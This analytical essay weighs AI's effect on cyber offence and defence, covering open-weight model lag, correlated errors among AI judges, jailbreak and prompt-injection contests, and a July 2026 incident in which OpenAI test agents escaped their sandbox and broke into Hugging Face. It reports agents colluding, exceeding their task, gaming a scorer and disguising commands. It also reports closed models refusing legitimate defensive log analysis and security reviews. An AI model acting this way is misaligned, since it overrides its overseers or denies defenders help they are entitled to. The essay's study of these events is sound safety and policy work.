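An attacker may need only one weakness to get into a system, so a defender can be much better than the attacker at each individual task and still lose. Suppose a system has ten flaws that both sides know about. The defender has a 90% chance of correctly repairing each one, and the attacker has a 47.5% chance of exploiting each flaw that remains (the 47.5% is from the first row of the table). If all these events are independent, the attacker has a 39% chance of getting in. With fifty flaws, the chance is 91%.

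But getting in is often only the start of an attack. In the matches that Balassone and colleagues staged, 13 attackers gained access, 6 of them captured the first target file, and only one took full control of the computer. If an attack has 32 steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. Defenders can interrupt an attack at any step by limiting what each account can do or noticing the intruder. The common saying that attackers need only one opening is therefore most accurate for systems with little protection behind the first barrier.

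The contests also leave out the delay in installing repairs. Agents changed their own computer directly, so repairs took effect immediately. In practice, a software company has to release a repair and thousands of organisations have to install it, often after checking that it won't interrupt their work. Balassone and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals are slow to install repairs and that their matches did not include such delays. They found no attacker advantage when both sides had the same 15 minutes, but an attacker who can use a new model within hours may face defenders who need months to install repairs.

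Attackers can also tolerate more failures than defenders can. A failed attack costs a few dollars and may alert the target, whereas a failed repair can shut down a service. An AI model that is right 70% of the time may therefore be more useful to attackers than to defenders until it becomes more reliable.

### Checking code first and proving it secure

Defenders have advantages that these contests only partly capture. A company that keeps its source code private can use AI to search it for flaws, while attackers must work from the finished program. Even with open-source software, developers can check a change before users install it. AI seems particularly good at checking changes. In DARPA's final, the teams' systems found 22 flaws that a standard method of automated testing had missed, 15 of them in tasks that directed the systems to a recent code change.

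If developers checked every change this way, they would introduce fewer new flaws. They could then work through the old ones until few remained, which is how defenders eventually win in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. But the final also showed that this is some way off, at least with 2025 models. Seven of the 63 flaws were not repaired by any of the teams' systems or by either of the two simpler agents.

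Defenders might eventually go further and prove software secure. In formal verification, someone writes down exactly what a program must and must not do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always complies. The proof covers every case, including those that testers never try. A better model doesn't help an attacker violate a property that really has been proved, so this would give defenders a permanent advantage.

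Such proofs have been difficult to produce because they take so much work. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, after roughly 20 person-years of work on fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Wireshark, one of the programs in DARPA's final, has 4.9 million lines. AI could greatly reduce the work, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks each step of the proof. People would still have to specify correctly what "secure" means and replace the old software already running in power stations and hospitals.

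A proof also covers only what it describes. The one attacker that took full control of a computer in the 2025 matches got in with a password left in a readable file, which perfect code would not have prevented. The long-run case for defence is therefore strong for software flaws but weaker for stolen passwords, careless settings and employees who are tricked.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

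Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking, because the lag is roughly the time defenders have to prepare. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is based on two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with difficulty ranging from suitable for people with no security background to suitable for experts with over ten years' experience. The second is simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

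The lag was shorter on the narrow tasks than in the simulated attack. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. In the simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. On the narrow tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, but in the simulation it fell behind the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI used fewer simulations than narrow tasks and treats the simulations as weaker evidence.

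One explanation is that a long attack requires a model to keep to a plan and recover from mistakes. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, supports this explanation. Irregular tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and concluded that closed models were ahead mainly in reliability over long operations, not in basic security knowledge. If so, better general planning ability could make open-weight models more dangerous even if nobody trains them to hack.

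The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These are estimates based on the developers' advertised prices. Low prices help a small organisation search its own systems for vulnerabilities, but they also let a criminal attempt many more attacks.

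DeepSeek V4-Pro's safeguards occasionally led it to refuse a task, but not consistently enough to prevent AISI from completing the evaluation. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it in July.

Closed models can give defenders a large advantage in ability even when open-weight models are only months behind. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was better, and completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, about three months after a closed model first did so. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome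 browser into complete attacks. The strongest closed models averaged 20 successes, and Kimi K3 had none.

Other measurements give similar lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind on an index by the research group Epoch AI. The average lag in general ability that Epoch AI has found since January 2026 is shorter, at four months, so it may understate how much time defenders have.

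The latest results, from December 2026, suggest that the lag has stayed about the same while open-weight models have become much more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot AI's newer Kimi model, whose weights came out in November, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Mythos 5, from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these networks, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference too small to show that Kimi is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

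If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A real target might notice the early failures and respond, but the test networks had no active defenders. AISI also gave the models a foothold inside "The Last Ones" and did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. The results are therefore good evidence about small, poorly protected organisations, but weaker evidence about those with a competent security team.

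Closed models have moved ahead again. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger protections and no planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards for the test. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027, which would leave defenders a year at most to prepare.

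## Whether more testers and more AI systems add independent checks

Supporters of broad access expect more testers to find more flaws. Many, like Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg, also expect a large number of AI systems to restrain a bad one. In both cases, greater numbers help only if the testers or systems fail independently of one another.

### Ten checkers and one blind spot

Suppose ten people check a model, and each misses a given flaw half the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. If they all miss the same flaws, the chance is one half, the same as with one tester.

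Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose 20% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all ten checkers share, and each independently misses 37.5% of the rest, so each misses half of all flaws. Together they catch almost everything outside the blind spot, so they miss about 20% of all flaws. Another thousand checkers of the same kind would still miss that 20%, but one outsider who catches half the flaws in the blind spot would cut the share missed to about 10%.

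### What large public contests found

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a month-long public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Every model failed repeatedly. In one scenario, participants got a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified as 14. Instructions hidden in material an agent read, such as a web page or a log file, worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests.

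A later contest tested only hidden instructions, and an attack usually counted only if the agent's final answer showed no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see more of the agent's situation than most real attackers could, so success rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

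Successful attacks increased roughly in line with attempts, without levelling off. Many participants reused techniques that had already worked, so this increase doesn't show that they kept finding new flaws. One template, used to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed all the attacks that used it. Dziemian and colleagues also found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A large contest may therefore help mainly because it is more likely to attract such people.

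Two tests by Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 show that it can mean little when a group of testers finds nothing. The company had built filters to stop its model from giving out information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours testing a prototype for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one. Anthropic then opened a newer version to the public for a week, and 339 people tested it in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past the filters on all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

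If each of the 339 participants had an independent one-in-339 chance of finding the universal jailbreak, a group of 183 would miss it 58% of the time. The first group's failure was therefore weak evidence that no such jailbreak existed. The comparison is rough, because the prototype refused far more harmless questions and the public version told participants at once whether an answer counted. Still, participants in the larger test found weaknesses, including answers in code and harmless words substituted for the names of chemicals, and Anthropic said it would use the findings in later versions.

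Participants in these contests could attack closed models without having their weights, and the developers could improve the safeguards afterwards. But a published attack on an open-weight model keeps working on existing copies. Dziemian and colleagues took this risk into account by publishing 95 attacks on an open-weight Qwen model, none of which had worked on a closed model. They gave developers the attacks on their own systems and shared the full set only with the British and American government institutes.

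It is harder to tell whether contests lead to repairs. When Dziemian and colleagues tried a set of successful attacks on other models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This is a real improvement, but the contest may not have caused it. New models also need new tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the hidden-instruction contest between late 2025 and August 2026.

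### What other languages added

Testers who speak other languages are more likely to notice what English speakers miss. In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts on language and culture from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in four models' answers. They flagged 2,209 answers, and trained reviewers confirmed 1,335 of them, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025). The reviewers confirmed 49.2% of the flagged answers in English and 67.2% of those in eight other languages. Another 308 people took part online and produced 1,887 confirmed cases. IMDA warns that the gap between languages partly reflects how well the testers knew each one.

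Outsiders would probably have missed some of these flaws even in English. One tester asked for a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use. The model wrote about three men regretting their crimes and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which the tester flagged as racial stereotyping. A reader who did not know the names or the stereotypes would not have noticed the problem.

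A language gap can also weaken safeguards against dangerous requests. In 2023, researchers at Brown University often got forbidden requests past the safeguards of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, by translating them into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. That model is now old, but the problem had not disappeared by the time IMDA held its second contest, in January 2026 (date from GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, 2026). More than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that one participant needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to get the data from an app in English. When the participant asked the same app in Khmer whether it knew any special words, it revealed the data immediately. This is a single case, and some of the apps had deliberately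 weak security.

Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* describes the first contest as an attempt to expose blind spots. IMDA also planned to turn the contest's results into automatic tests, which would let developers check later models without bringing the experts back. It is unclear how many of the flaws developers have fixed.

A few dozen well-chosen people may be better at finding this kind of flaw than thousands of additional English speakers. The contests are therefore stronger evidence for building technical skill in many language communities than for giving everyone access. Cambodia benefits from having people who can test a model in Khmer and reach someone able to fix it, whether or not most Cambodians use the model.

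### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

AI models often make the same mistakes, even though competing companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would have produced 33%. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

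Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the models' accuracy. If the trend continues, the strongest systems, which would have to restrain one another, will be the least independent.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms picked a model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants received no interview, compared with the 0.3% (0.75^20) expected if the rankings had been independent. Part of this gap is reasonable, because a poor candidate should do badly everywhere. But when one model underrates a good candidate, the others are more likely to do so too, so applying to more firms helps that candidate less than it would if the rankings were independent.

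Developers increasingly use panels of models to judge the work of other models, so researchers have tried to measure how much each additional judge contributes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. If k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, the panel is worth about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were worth 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6. As a rough guide, if each checker misses a flaw half the time, ten independent checkers would all miss it about once in a thousand times, but ten checkers worth only two independent ones would all miss it about a quarter of the time.

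All nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected less than once. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how similar their errors were, and the most similar pair came from Anthropic and Google. Letting the models reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

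Human panels came out about twice as independent as AI panels. But Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people share would not count as one. The comparison therefore probably overstates how independent people are.

Larger panels did little better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested 32 judges on similar questions and found that they were still worth only about two independent votes on whether an answer was right or wrong. Choosing less similar judges helped more. When Li and colleagues took the most accurate small panels and replaced one or two top models with weaker but less similar ones, the panels became 25% to 56% more diverse by a broader measure, and slightly more accurate.

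A group's usefulness also depends on how its members' answers are combined. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4%, so a group like this could be very useful if people can easily check every dissenting answer. They often can with software flaws, because a tester can run the attack and see whether it works. One model's warning that another is hiding its intentions is much harder to check, and a majority vote would tend to reject it.

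Comparing models' answers can expose some shared mistakes, since contradictory answers cannot all be right. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this method misses shared errors that are consistent with one another.

AI judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers and found that similar models got higher marks even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a version of the test with known answers.

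Bostrom warned that slightly modified copies of one model may share its flaws, so broad access doesn't necessarily make AI systems more diverse. Five separately developed closed models could provide more independent checks than a million adapted copies of one open-weight model. Open weights could increase diversity if people used them to build systems that differ substantially from the original.

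Most of these studies used exam questions or simple judgements, and many of the models are now old. The studies are better evidence about whether one model would notice another's mistake than about whether different systems would pursue the same harmful goal, which they don't measure.

### Cooperation and collusion

Even systems that make different mistakes may not restrain one another if they cooperate against the people they serve. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) nevertheless hypothesize in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend to make people better off overall. Cooperative competence is their term for the ability of people and machines to find ways to make one another better off by understanding each other, communicating, making credible promises and building institutions.

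They give three arguments. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and if nearly everyone can cooperate, few people are left outside to suffer from it. Second, coercive skills, which often improve at the same time, tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train stay about as strong relative to each other. Third, larger cooperative groups have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones, both in evolution and in human history.

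Dafoe and colleagues present this as a starting hypothesis and discuss several ways it could fail. Criminals can also cooperate, at the expense of victims outside their group. An agent that understands others well enough to reach an agreement can also deceive or threaten them. The argument that coercive skills cancel out works best when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. For destructive abilities, Dafoe and colleagues rely on deterrence, citing the restraint of leaders with nuclear weapons. Deterrence wouldn't restrain the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, or an AI that expected to win.

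The historical argument is also weaker than it looks, because larger groups may have done better partly by being better at coercion. Many large states grew by conquering their neighbours, and according to the paper itself, competition between groups probably drove the growth of cooperation.

Collusion is the most relevant danger in relying on AI systems to balance one another. Dafoe and colleagues cite arguments from economics and law that firms using AI to set prices may collude even without explicit communication. Competition protects customers only as long as sellers don't cooperate too well, and AI systems can check one another only under the same condition. Better cooperation would make it easier for them to coordinate with a rogue system as well as against one.

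### Whether rival agents would contain a rogue one

Containing a rogue AI requires at least one other system to notice it, choose to oppose it, be strong enough to stop it and act in time. If ten independent agents each had a 50% chance of noticing, at least one almost certainly would. But if the other three steps each had an 80% chance of success, containment would still work only about 51% of the time. Adding agents would raise that figure only if the new agents were also more willing to act, stronger or faster.

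A conspiracy is harder to keep secret when more agents are involved, because any one of them can report it and expose the rest. This is the best reason to expect many agents to be safer than a few, but it holds only if the agents decide separately. A thousand copies of one model might all make the same choice without communicating, so for this purpose the number of different models matters more than the number of agents.

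A rogue system might also attack the agents guarding it, for example by hiding instructions in files they read. The contest results suggest that an attack that fools the most resistant guard could often fool the others too. Dziemian and colleagues took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their contest, and tried them on the other models. The attacks worked between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model.

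The evidence for containment is thus fairly good for ordinary failures but weak for a capable rogue system. If a company's purchasing agent starts placing absurd orders, its suppliers' or bank's agents could well notice, and a person can switch it off. A rogue system more capable than its rivals could avoid the mistakes those rivals know how to detect, or persuade them to ignore what they see.

People who want AI systems to check one another would probably gain more from varying the checks than from adding agents. They could combine models trained separately on different data with checks that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as fixed spending limits or a human signature for irreversible actions. They could also stop the monitors from exchanging messages with the system they watch, and investigate a single warning even when most monitors detect no problem.

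## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and spent more than two days inside the systems of Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected them and shut them out before it knew whose they were. This is the closest any case has come to a real test of whether outsiders with their own AI can deal with a system that its developer failed to contain.

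Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew which models had attacked it. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that the models were its own, and published a technical report in August. Hugging Face released a detailed technical timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026) quotes the timeline's summary in full in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

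### From a test to a break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It had switched off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to measure the models' full ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be especially persistent. They had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal package server. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

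Many of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from this group. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face inferred that they had broken in to steal the solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about how the test scored them. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. The attack therefore could not have raised their scores.

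OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found one another by leaving messages on the package server, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. When one agent paused for this reason, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. This is discouraging for anyone who expects many agents to restrain a bad one, although the main participants were copies of a single model.

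On 9 July the agents took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. The next day they found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset. On Saturday 11 July they uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers expose secrets and then run the agents' commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from running code in a single process to having administrator-level access in several server clusters in less than 13 hours.

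Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. Few of the weaknesses that let the agents spread were unusual. One of the most important was a shared system account that had full administrator rights by mistake, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), by the IT company noze. Hugging Face concluded that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders" (quoted in Willison, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026).

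### How Hugging Face responded

Hugging Face already used a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of signals from this system exposed the intrusion, but too slowly. According to noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but the company had not rated them as urgent or connected them while the attack was spreading. Almost 58 hours passed between the first leak of secrets and the agents' last recorded action on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

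The team closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected servers. Rob Lee, a former research chief at the security training organisation SANS, writes that the team rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell whether code was stray material from the test or a real tool for hiding an intrusion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists three measures that worked: replacing credentials in bulk, using servers that can be rebuilt instead of repaired, and reconstructing the timeline with AI.

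The team needed the reconstruction to learn which secrets the agents had taken. Nobody could read 17,600 actions by hand in time, and the agents had scrambled much of their traffic. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the team found the rest after working out the key to the scrambled traffic. Hugging Face estimates that its own AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

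The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to hold test problems and solutions. They also copied four of the company's private code repositories, according to OpenAI. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public.

### Why the closed models refused

Hugging Face first sent the logs to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models for analysis, rather than to an open model. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that these models "refused a large part of that work". The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one.

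The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was sharing its feedback with the providers. It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS gives the same advice and doesn't consider a procedure for requesting exceptions an adequate substitute.

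Other defenders had similar trouble. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that wanted a security review of its own open-source project. The team tried Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their makers' coding tools, but both refused, one by stopping early and the other by trying to hand the work to a weaker model. The review involved no live attack, so the safeguards were also blocking routine preventive work.

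After the intrusion, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for vetted defenders, and encouraged others to apply. This helps organisations that apply in advance, but a company that hasn't applied before it discovers an intrusion is in much the same position as Hugging Face was.

### What OpenAI noticed

OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that this discovery came late, after staff had seen many earlier signs.

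| Date in 2026 | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents use exposed accounts to create a repository and relay traffic | A team sees agents leaving messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the test, but they let it continue |
| 5 July | | Staff find that agents have taken over the package server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resume |
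| 11 July | Agents enter the production systems | |
| 13 July | Staff cut the agents off | |
| 16 July | The company discloses the intrusion | |
| 17 July | | Staff ask Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data is affected |
| 19 July | | An alert prompts a new investigation |
| 20 July | Staff confirm that they have already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and report them |
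| 21 July | | The company discloses its role |

The 19 July alert came six days after Hugging Face ended the intrusion and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network. Willison notes from the company's later conference talk that OpenAI linked this activity to the intrusion only after it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that some were already gone. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to understand what its models had done.

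The people who saw the first signs in May did not handle the July outage, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. The company has since extended its automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning. It calculates that the new system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI missed the attack and made this estimate in hindsight, but the estimate suggests that the company had a realistic chance to prevent the intrusion.

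OpenAI could also withdraw the model, which Hugging Face could not do. By 23 July it had shut down the work it knew involved the research model's family and locked away the weights, and it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with an open-weight model, Hugging Face could still have expelled the agents, but nobody could have stopped the criminal from sending them elsewhere.

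### Whether access or skill made the difference

Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The case supports part of this. A provider's policy kept defenders from using the models they had chosen when they urgently needed help, but no provider could refuse them GLM-5.2 or switch it off.

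But Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis, not with detecting or stopping the agents. A closed model could probably have done the same analysis if its provider had approved the company beforehand, although Hugging Face would then have had to send its logs outside the company. So the incident is good evidence that defenders need a capable model they can count on, and weaker evidence that the model's weights must be public. The same weights were also available to attackers, and one incident in which they helped a defender doesn't show how many attacks they made possible.

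Most victims could also have done little with the weights. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Hugging Face ran a version compressed to about four bits per parameter, which still needs at least 375 gigabytes of memory. A commenter on the company's disclosure thought four small desktop AI computers would be enough, so hardware may be the lesser problem. The team also had to get the model running during an emergency, build analysis agents around it, decode the traffic and rebuild the servers. Hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and more than 130 people signed the technical timeline in addition to its four authors. A hospital with the same weights would probably still have needed outside specialists.

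Hugging Face's team was skilled but still didn't keep the agents out, and luck helped in the response. The team could reconstruct so much because it retrieved the agents' logs from the base the agents had set up at Modal's customer. The attack had also weakened greatly by itself by the time the defenders cut the connection. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons they could not establish, and the number of actions Hugging Face recorded fell from 7,677 on the Saturday to 3,892 on the Sunday and 1,130 on the Monday.

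Outside researchers helped in a different way after the attack. Two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Their findings revised Hugging Face's account of what the agents were seeking. Nobody could have done this by examining Hugging Face's systems alone. The researchers depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions.

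### Why the damage was limited

The damage was small largely because the agents were not trying to cause any. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that whenever an agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Agents with a different aim could have used the same access to delete data or alter software that other companies download. The agents in this intrusion had more than a day to do so after gaining administrator-level access.

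A more secretive system might also have gone unnoticed for longer. The agents did try to deceive the test's scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, always on a small scale. But OpenAI saw little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. Hugging Face's success is therefore reassuring about a reckless system that leaves traces everywhere, but not about one that sets out to cause a catastrophe and hides its preparations.

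The origin of the attack is awkward for both sides of the access debate. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, so restricting downloads would not have prevented the intrusion. Giving everybody a model would not have prevented it either, since Hugging Face had one and was broken into anyway. Better containment at OpenAI would have prevented it, but containment there will help less once others have similar systems. OpenAI expects many models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

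### Who noticed the other escapes

OpenAI itself usually found the problem in its other known cases from 2026. Axios reports that the day before the company acknowledged the Hugging Face intrusion, it described a separate incident in which it had paused an unreleased model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. While reviewing the July attack, OpenAI also found that agents had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other online services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It promised to tell the services' owners. Its investigators also traced the agents' use of Hugging Face accounts in May, which was unrelated to the July break-in.

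These cases don't prove that developers are better than victims at noticing incidents. In the most serious one, the victim noticed first. A developer can search its own records once it knows what to look for, whereas the owner of a single misused account may never see anything odd. When the victim notices nothing, the public learns of the incident only if the developer finds and discloses it.

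## Giving defenders access first

Staged access is a compromise between keeping a model closed and letting everyone use it. It is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same ability. Anthropic and OpenAI have run large programmes like this in computer security since early 2026. The results so far suggest that defenders now find flaws much faster than they can fix them.

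### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that societies should prepare for dangerous AI abilities before they spread, because they can't stop them from spreading. She was responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such AI from malicious users by tracking advanced chips, locking down model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that terrorists would try to misuse it, but she points out that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that controls on AI would likewise become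 more intrusive and less effective.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the economics behind this. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper to train a model to a given standard, so more people can afford one. They also let the biggest spenders train a better model for the same money. Suppose costs halve every year and a model with some dangerous ability costs $800 million to train today. After three years, a developer with $100 million can train that model, but a developer with $800 million can train one that would cost $6.4 billion today. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a dangerous ability first, and can warn others while it is still rare.

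Toner calls the time this leaves for preparation an "adaptation buffer". It starts when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available, so both better forecasts and later releases lengthen it. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Many of the preparations she suggests don't need AI, such as training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by whether they avoid a harmful use of AI, defend against it or remedy the damage. It presents them as a complement to restrictions on the models.

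Toner doesn't promise that the buffer will be long enough. If AI improves very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years of each other. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

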